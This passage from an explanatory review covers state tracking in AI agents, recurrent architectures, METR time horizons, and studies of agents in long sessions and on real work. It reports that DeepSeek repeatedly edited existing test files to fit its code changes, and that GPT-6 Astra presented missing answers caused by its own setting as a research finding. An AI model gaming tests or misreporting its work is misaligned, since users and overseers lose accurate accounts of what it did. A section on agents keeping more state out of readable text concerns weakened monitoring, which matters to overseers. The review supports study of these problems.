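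Agents that see the true state don't always act on it either. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an instruction file that told them to use `print` in projects where every existing module used `logging`. The agents mostly followed the file. This may be because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and models are trained to prioritize instructions. Adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence when the two disagree made agents follow the code in nine out of ten choices across 40 projects.

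### Effects and intentions that tools don't report

Sometimes an agent's action changes more than the tool reports. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment leaves the employee with more than three items, so one workflow lowers the employee's security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent sees only that its assignments succeeded.

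A database query could reveal the new clearance level, but the agent has no particular reason to run one. When Gupta and colleagues also showed agents a log of every database change, the success rate rose up to sevenfold. The agents may still have been unreliable, since a rise from 5 to 35 percent would be sevenfold. Such logs can be slow and expensive to produce, and many agents would not have permission to read them.

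An agent can try to work out the hidden rules instead. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) presents a method that records suspected rules and side effects, along with state changes supported by evidence. On Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, this method completed the highest share of tasks without breaking a policy with each of four models. It can learn a side effect only if a later observation reveals it.

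A program can enforce rules that a company already knows. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that many tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even a booking cancellation that company policy forbids. Fixed checks that read the relevant records before each action substantially raised success rates. But someone has to write these checks, and the checks can only use recorded facts.

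Translating a situation into a form a tool can use also causes errors. In Guo and colleagues' test, the solver always found the right answer, but the models still failed on 6 to 24 percent of the deeper problems because they made mistakes formatting the request or copying the result. These problems were already lists of numbers. A request to keep an old interface working until an important customer has moved to the new one is much harder to put in a database, because whether the customer has moved may depend on a conversation nobody wrote down. The agent can ask whether the customer has moved, but it will do so only if it suspects that something has changed.

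Other agents' work causes a similar problem, even when every edit is on record. If two agents edit the same line, version control reports a conflict. But if one changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars while another adds a call to it elsewhere, the two edits usually merge without a warning. The program then charges the wrong amounts unless a test covers the new call.

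## Architectures that carry state forward inside the network

Written reasoning, memory and tools all keep the state outside the network, so the model has to read it back in to use it. A network could instead pass its activations forward from one token to the next. A standard transformer does this only partly, because later tokens can use a result from its fortieth layer only in the layers above that one.

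Mozer and colleagues sort the possible changes by the direction of the recurrence and by how many input tokens the network reads for each recurrent step. Recurrence over depth runs the same layers repeatedly, while recurrence over steps passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

| Recurrence | Several tokens per recurrent step | One token per recurrent step | Several recurrent steps per token |
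|---|---|---|---|
| Over depth | Looped transformer, which repeats its layers on the whole text | Recirculation, which sends deep activations back down as each new token arrives | No known example |
| Over steps | Block-recurrent transformer, which passes a state between blocks of text | Mamba and DeltaNet, which update a fixed-size state at every token | DeltaProduct, which updates its state several times per token |
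| Over both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer, in which lower layers can use earlier tokens' deep activations | COCONUT, which feeds its activations back in as input before it reads on |

### Why more loops only delay the limit

A looped transformer with 20 layers that runs five times has the depth of a 100-layer network but the weights of a 20-layer one. Some methods add loops to an existing model without further training. However, all tokens go through the first loop together, then the second, so the state still moves up the stack with each update until no layers remain. Looping delays that point, and with pairwise merging the delay can be long. Removing the limit would require the number of loops to grow with the length of the text.

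Full recurrence over steps also removes this limit. The network sends the result from its top layers back to the bottom when it reads the next token, so all the layers are available for every update. As with older recurrent networks, training can then no longer process a whole text in parallel, so a text of 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 sequential passes instead of one. Mozer and colleagues argue that any network that can apply arbitrary updates indefinitely has to give up this parallelism. A model generates text one token at a time anyway, so most of the extra time is spent on training and on reading long prompts.

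As a compromise, they suggest that a network could pass its state forward once per sentence or block instead of once per token. With blocks of 100 tokens, the training text would need 80 sequential steps, although the depth limit would still apply within each block. They also suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence only in a later, shorter stage.

### Linear updates and the missing swap

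Some recurrent layers keep parallel training by restricting the update rule to the form

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t)

Here h is the state, a list of numbers. The input x_t determines the matrix A, which multiplies the old state, and b, the new information added to the result. Two consecutive updates of this form are equivalent to one update of the same form, so the network can merge updates in pairs and process a long text in parallel.

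Many of these layers still share the transformer's limit. In Mamba, A multiplies each number in the state separately, so it can never swap two numbers, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that such layers stay within TC0. DeltaNet instead uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where k is a direction the network computes for each token and β controls how strongly the update acts along it. Suppose the state holds 3 and 7, and k points along the difference between them. With β = 1 both become 5, and with β = 2 they swap. The original DeltaNet kept β at or below 1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues raised the maximum to 2, which lets A have a negative eigenvalue and so flip the state along k. This makes five-object tracking possible.

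This is consistent with Mozer and colleagues' claim about parallel training. Successive reorderings of five objects always combine into a single reordering, but the updates of an arbitrary program may not combine into anything compact.

Most companies that use recurrent layers do so for reasons other than state tracking. Hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with attention, need less memory on long texts. *Priming* (2026) gives this as a reason for their growing use in long agent tasks. According to Merrill and colleagues, the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out the extension that allows swaps.

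### What Olmo Hybrid gained

*Olmo Hybrid* provides the best comparison at scale. Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters. They kept full attention in every fourth layer and replaced the other layers, which could attend only to the most recent tokens, with Gated DeltaNet. This version of DeltaNet can also let old information fade, and they included the extension that allows swaps. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, mostly with Olmo 3's data and settings.

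The hybrid learned faster. It reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. The table shows some later results, in percent:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after a second training phase on selected data | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, same phase | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science questions, same phase | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| RULER, a long-context test, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
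| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, after chat training | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics, after chat training | 23.5 | 10.1 |

The 14.1-point gain on RULER that Merrill and colleagues highlight includes the effect of a new method for extending the model to long texts. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6 points. The hybrid's losses after chat training may come from the training recipe, which was developed for the transformer, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary. Still, the hybrid did not show a general advantage on problems with many steps.

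Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why better state tracking might speed up learning in general. They assume that predicting text consists of many small tasks, some common and some rare. If a network can represent a task exactly, it can learn a compact rule for it. Otherwise it has to approximate the task with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. A network that can represent more tasks exactly would then learn more from each training token.

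Their own experiments don't support giving state tracking the credit. The extension that allows swaps was decisive in small networks. On the program that rearranges five positions in a list and then asks for one of the bits, a hybrid with the extension stayed essentially perfect with 128 swaps and 128 bits, while one without it scored 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. But in language models with about a billion parameters, the extension made almost no difference. Prediction error on standard benchmark tasks, in bits per byte of text, was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.669 for the hybrid with the extension and 0.667 for the hybrid without it.

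Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, and point out that nobody knows whether Gated DeltaNet without the extension can still solve some problems that transformers can't. They also found that a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, which stay within TC0, did worse than the transformer at this size (0.698). That fits the theory, but Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet differ in other ways too, so although the gain from recurrent layers looks real, its cause remains unclear.

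### Learning to track variables from code

A network that can represent swaps still has to learn them from the kind of data that language models train on. Earlier tests usually gave the network the correct state after every update. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network only to predict the next token in text that looks like a Python session. Commands in the session reorder five variables, and an occasional `print` reveals part of the state.

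Siems and colleagues trained three networks with 280 million parameters on 15,000 such sessions of up to 64 commands, with up to eight commands between prints. In all five repetitions, DeltaNet with the extension learned to track the variables and kept doing so in sessions longer than any it had trained on. DeltaNet without the extension and the transformer did not. An already trained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, could learn simple swaps from sessions with frequent prints, but its accuracy fell quickly as the prints became rarer.

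The researchers also found where the successful network tracked state. In one part of layer 12, β was close to 2, the value needed for a swap, for most tokens. Restricting β to the old range in that part alone sharply reduced accuracy, while doing so in any other part of the layer made no difference. This is much stronger evidence that the network solved the task by tracking state than a benchmark score would be.

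Real programs are harder because a reader often can't see which update happened. If a line swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, the network has to treat both orders as equally likely. An agent has the same problem when it calls an outside service and doesn't learn whether the request went through.

When a later observation rules out some of the possibilities, the probabilities of the rest must be scaled up so that they add to one. The scaling factor depends on the current state, so a linear update cannot apply it, because its matrix A depends only on the input. The network could instead store the unscaled probabilities and scale them when it produces its output. But if every observation rules out half of the remaining probability, the total of the stored numbers halves each time. After 100 observations it is below 10⁻³⁰, and eventually the computer rounds the numbers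 to zero.

Siems and colleagues show that this happens with two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but they don't rule out a better one and did not test trained networks on the problem. The difficulty disappears if the network sees the full state often enough, because each full observation lets it start again from a known state. An agent that regularly rereads its files may therefore never run into it.

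### Small errors that never shrink

Even when every update is visible, a network's internal values always contain some error. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a recurrent network with linear (affine) updates of the form above cannot both track the states exactly and correct these errors.

For example, a network might store two states as the numbers 0 and 1. After updates that cancel out, such as the same swap done twice, it must return 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. The only rule of the form ax + b that does both has a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves every number unchanged. So if a small error has turned 0 into 0.1, the value stays at 0.1. A nonlinear network can have a rule that pulls 0.1 back towards 0 and 0.9 back towards 1.

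New errors therefore add to old ones. If each update adds an error of 0.001, a state that should stay at 0 reaches 0.5 after 500 updates, halfway to 1, and the network can no longer distinguish the two states. Errors in varying directions partly cancel, so the state takes longer to drift that far.

Chung and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequence of three-object reorderings on which the best version of each network was at least 90 percent accurate:

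| Network | Update rule | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | Failed in training | Failed in training |
| Mamba-3 | Linear | Failed in training | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | Failed in training | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Linear | 400 | 200 |
| Recurrent network with gates that depend only on the input | Linear | 500 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 |

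When noise was added to its internal state, the simple recurrent network shrank the resulting error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Among the linear networks, the point at which errors began to blur the states together was a good predictor of how long tracking would last (correlation 0.87). But one linear network reached the longest test length, so the theorem doesn't mean every such network fails within a practical number of steps.

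TC0 circuits can track three objects, so the proven limit doesn't explain these failures, and an architecture that escapes the limit can still have them. A similar effect may occur in full-sized models. After chat training, Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some software settings, and storing the recurrent state at higher numerical precision made the scores similar again. Merrill and colleagues suspect that tiny rounding differences build up from one state update to the next.

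DeltaNet's success on long Python sessions is compatible with the theorem. A linear network can't remove an error by itself, but it can overwrite part of its state with a value it has just read, and the occasional prints may have supplied such values. Written reasoning has a similar advantage. When a model writes "b = 1", it has to choose a definite token, so any slight imprecision in its activations disappears, although a wrong token stays in the text.

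Nonlinear updates correct errors but can't be merged in the way that makes linear layers fast to train. Chung and colleagues mention two possible ways around this, but tested neither: new methods for training nonlinear networks in parallel, and mixtures of linear layers with attention or nonlinear layers.

### What an agent comparison would need

The tests so far use shuffled variables or general benchmarks, and neither shows whether a recurrent agent would track a codebase more accurately over thousands of steps. Testing this would require three models with the same training data, size and tools, one without recurrence, one with recurrent layers but no swap extension, and one with both. The tasks should vary the tracking load d while keeping the length the same. If only the model with the extension improved as d grew, state tracking would be the likely reason.

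In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba with a transformer called Pythia in a way that meets some of these conditions. Both models had 1.4 billion parameters and had been trained on the same text collection. The team trained them further on records of agents fixing a bug by passing a missing variable through a chain of functions, each in its own file. The training codebases had up to 16 functions.

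When both models learned from a real coding agent, the transformer did better on small codebases, solving more than 90 percent of them. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba held up much better, but only if it had learned to work in rounds, for example by running the code, changing a few files and running it again. It failed on large codebases when it had learned to print every file and then write all the changes at once.

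Malach and colleagues give a simple reason why working in rounds matters. A network with fixed memory has only a limited number of internal states, so it can produce only a limited number of different long answers. If it can keep going back to files or another outside store, it no longer has to hold everything in its own memory.

Mamba cannot do the hard kind of state tracking, so something else must explain its advantage. One possibility is that the transformer performed poorly on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. The models were also small and the bug was artificial, so the experiment provides little evidence about current agents.

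Having a recurrent state doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two hybrid models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, on text adventures and on a simulated world in which an agent finds and moves objects. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 completed 78.5 percent of one set of text adventures. Preventing the recurrent layers from carrying over information from earlier parts of the text reduced this to 52 percent, while preventing attention from doing so reduced it to 4 percent.

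An added training exercise let the model reach the earlier text only through its recurrent state. Qwen3.5's success rate on a task about placing objects next to each other rose from 46 to 73 percent, and Nemotron-H's rose from 30 to 47 percent. Total training computation stayed the same. The gains were larger in the simulated world, where runs averaged 134 steps, than in the text adventures, where runs averaged 42.

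This suggests that current hybrids leave some of their memory unused. But Lee and colleagues didn't test a plain transformer on these tasks, so the results don't show whether hybrids make better agents. They also aren't evidence of the hard kind of tracking, since Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2 layers and Qwen3.5 lacks the swap extension.

A recurrent agent would still depend on its harness. If the harness replaces a long history with a summary, the network has to rebuild its state from the summary and would lose any fact the summary leaves out, unless the software saves the old activations and restores them.

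### Less state in readable text

When an agent writes down its estimate of the state, a person or a monitoring program can compare the text with the real environment. Nobody can read activations this way. Siems and colleagues found the part of a small network that did the tracking, but they were looking for one known task, and locating a computation is easier than reading an agent's whole picture of a codebase.

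Ordinary transformers have to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows. Full recurrence would remove this requirement. COCONUT, for example, feeds its activations back in as input where a standard model would write out its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's results without chain-of-thought showed that models are also doing more without visible reasoning, which doesn't require a new architecture. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

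Astra's design is not public, so its results are not evidence that recurrence caused the change. An agent with a hidden state would still leave a record of its commands, file edits and messages, so a monitor could check what the agent did but would have less evidence of what it believed at the time. If an agent deleted the wrong database, the log would show the deletion but might not show whether the agent had lost track of which copy was live.

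## What measured task lengths say about the forecast

Most of the experiments described so far isolate one part of an agent. METR's time horizons measure how well the whole agent, including its model, memory and tools, does on complete tasks. If agents always lost track of the state beyond a certain number of updates, their horizons should stop growing once most tasks required more updates than that.

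### Human time and state updates

METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. That average is the task's length. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

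METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon is therefore not the length of time an agent can work alone.

The time a task takes a person doesn't measure how many state updates it involves either. Someone could spend an hour entering 300 payments into an account, which changes the state 300 times, or an hour looking for a faulty line in a program, which may not change the state at all.

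METR excludes work that is long only because it repeats. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Debugging this way requires state tracking, but the agent can reread the files and rerun the program, so its tracking load d may stay low throughout.

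Horizons also differ between kinds of work for reasons that have little to do with state tracking. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Horizons also depend on the testing software. When METR switched to different software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 to 78 minutes, and the fall in o3's scores was too consistent to be chance.

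### Tasks that take a person a week

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

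GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, or 1/600 of a 40-hour week. At the current rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, reaching roughly ten working weeks by late 2027.

The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, doesn't necessarily mean progress has sped up this year. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

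The estimates are least certain for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data included only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only 4 reliably. By May 2026, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

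The human times for long tasks are uncertain as well. Of the 31 tasks of at least 8 hours in METR's January suite, only 5 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but having several professionals each spend weeks on the same task is expensive.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article connects this weakness to training by reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success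 is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

A model can know the full current state and still design a useless test. So if agents stall on open-ended work, that alone would not show that they had reached a limit on state tracking.

### Ten times as long is not always ten times as hard

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated its shape from the results.

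They found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. A model therefore has to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted success on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's type of curve did, on all 12 of their measures.

The correction mostly changes the estimates for older models, whose horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the plot was almost identical to METR's after rescaling.

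Their analysis matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows the shape of f, which relates difficulty to task length, for tasks that take weeks or months. If difficulty levels off there, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even though agents track state as well as before. A change in the trend would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what made the longer tasks harder.

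### Why 80 percent horizons are so much shorter

Ord's half-life model, with its constant failure rate, predicts an 80 percent horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent one. METR's estimates are lower. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists the figures for o3 and GPT-5:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
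| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |

The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, made before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. With four models and wide error margins, the table can't establish a trend, but all four ratios are below 0.32.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If each of its six attempts at a task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same outcome only about 3 percent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of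 cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts had been independent.

So on many tasks the result depends on whether the model can do the task at all, not on random slips that accumulate over time. Tracking errors could still cause some of the failures, because some of these errors recur at the same point in every run, like the jump from 40 to 48 in the MD5 experiment. But an agent may also fail every time because it doesn't know a particular technique.

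Some of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. The formula has only two parameters, and the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can shorten the estimated 80 percent horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR therefore warns that the 80 percent figure is not a fully independent estimate.

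The 80 percent horizons of the three older models also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely depends on length, so a slight change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes.

For much practical work, even 80 percent reliability is too low. METR says that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it is at least 98 percent reliable. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

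### Real work at Epoch

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to solve them, unlike most office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on an index of many other benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from that extrapolation.

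Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks its own staff do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models such tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models named in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, shows what the failures can look like. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result.

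Some details of two of these failures are public. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but made a chart that was too cluttered to read easily.

The chart error is a failure of judgment. The experiment error could involve lost state, if Astra had lost track of its own setting by the time it wrote up the results. But it could just as well have kept track of that limit and never used it to explain the results. Two examples can't show what share of the failures came from lost state. To measure that, Epoch would have to ask the models for the relevant facts before each mistake, or supply the facts and see whether the mistake disappeared.

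The general pattern points more towards judgment. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues removed one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at it.

### Sessions that never reset

Benchmarks usually start every task with an empty context, but a deployed agent may do several tasks in the same session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) compared the two setups by having agents work through up to 20 or 40 tasks in a row. They took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 (a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar) and SWE-Bench Pro (bugs and feature requests from real codebases), and left the tasks and scoring unchanged.

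The conversation and the agent's own files carried over from task to task. In GAIA2, the state of the phone also carried over, including any damage the agent had done. In SWE-Bench Pro, the software restored the codebase to the right version before each task and notified the agent of the change.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did almost as well as when they started fresh, with average losses of 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency also fell. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A similar measure fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and test.

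All three models also wrote 20 to 60 percent fewer tokens per task than in fresh sessions, and on GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. Part of the drop was efficiency, because an agent that already knows a codebase needs to read fewer files, but part was carelessness. DeepSeek edited existing test files to fit its code changes 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

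An agent can also carry a wrong assumption from one task to the next in a script it reuses. One agent wrote a script to fetch contacts ten at a time and stop at 130. The script stayed in the agent's folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2 percent of the time when their scripts had a fixed stopping point and 86.7 percent of the time when their scripts checked whether they had everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap.

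All three agents on SWE-Bench Pro did worse when they could keep up to a million tokens instead of summarising at around 200,000. With the longer context, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 lower and DeepSeek 15.1 lower. So information lost in summaries can't be the main cause of the drop.

Training helped a lot. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on simulated phone tasks and then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, which was not part of this training:

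| Extra training | Fresh sessions (% solved) | One long session (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks, each with an empty context | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks, each after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the gain came from training with a long history in the context. After the full training, the model also ran tests more often in long sessions, about 2.7 times per task instead of 1.1.

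The training added no layers, so the proven limit can't explain the part of the gap that disappeared. Froger and colleagues don't separate the possible causes of the original drop, which include outdated beliefs, lossy summaries and reduced effort. Their tasks were also independent. An agent that spends weeks on one project has a harder problem, because its later work has to build on its earlier work.

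### Long runs that succeeded

Agents have nevertheless finished some very large projects. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor) and a large game that agents moved to a new platform. Each would have taken a person weeks or months, although the agents' measured horizons at the time were only hours long. Each project was also unusually well defined. A detailed specification, or an old version of the program to compare with, lets an agent see what is still missing without remembering its earlier steps.

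Larger examples come from mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have worked about 880,000 hours in total, but no single line of reasoning could have lasted longer than 88. By METR's definition, work that splits across thousands of agents is not one very long task. The same month, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days.

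In this kind of work, a proof checker can hold much of the state. It records exactly what the agents have proved and what remains, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent can start on one part of the proof knowing only the statement it has to prove and the results it may use, so it has little to track even after others have worked for days. A mistake in one part can't silently spread to the rest the way a wrong total did in the running-sum experiments.

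The checker doesn't record which approaches have failed or which look promising, so agents still need to keep track of that, and someone has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could also follow a proof that people had found in the 1990s. These projects show that very long work is possible without any single model tracking all of it. They are weaker evidence about a project at a company, where nothing checks every step and a customer may change the requirements.

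### Three forecasts

Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the decline they measured after 20 to 30 exact steps to the architecture, and they come close to forecasting that the limit will constrain models as tasks get longer. If their view applies to agents, reliability should stall on work with long chains of dependent updates that no tool records. It wouldn't necessarily stall on other work, since their models did much better with a solver.

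Horizons have grown to a work week, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of a few dozen state updates. But METR's tasks give agents files to reread and programs to run, so a stall would be less likely to appear there than in work where much of the state isn't recorded.

Cotra sets out the case that scaffolding, the software and organisation around the model, will make the limit irrelevant. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among people, because each step depends on the exact state of the code. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones. Once agents can reliably do tasks of, say, 80 hours, some could act as managers and others as workers. With good enough records, no agent would have to keep track of the whole project.

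On this view, horizons should grow faster as tasks get longer, or even stop being meaningful. METR similarly argues that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need for a task, since this is closer to the time required for the part that can't be divided.

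Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people do better on a project when they understand it as a whole, and much of that understanding never gets written down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the overall picture might take two months. Cotra's predictions also show how uncertain these forecasts are. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March had raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. The reported work week falls between these estimates, though the November suite contains different tasks.

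Mozer and colleagues argue for changing the architecture so that a model can carry its state forward without writing it down. Larger models with more layers could also combine more updates in a single pass. If either approach removes the limit in practice, models should track longer and longer sequences without tools, and they should improve most on tasks that require the most tracking.

GPT-6 Astra's higher scores without written reasoning would fit this forecast. The newsletter Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", which suggests that it runs some of its layers more than once. But looping only delays the limit, and a better architecture would not help an agent that never finds out that a customer has changed the requirements.

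Rising horizons are compatible with all three forecasts, so METR's main chart can't decide between them. A better test would keep the human time of the tasks constant and vary the number of dependent updates since the last observation:

| If this forecast is right | As dependent updates increase, without tools | As dependent updates increase, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| The limit will bind | Success collapses, even after more training | Success holds up only where a tool can record or reveal the state |
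| Scaffolding makes it irrelevant | Success may still collapse | Success stays about the same |
| Architecture or scale removes it | Newer models hold up for longer | Tools matter less for tracking than they do now |
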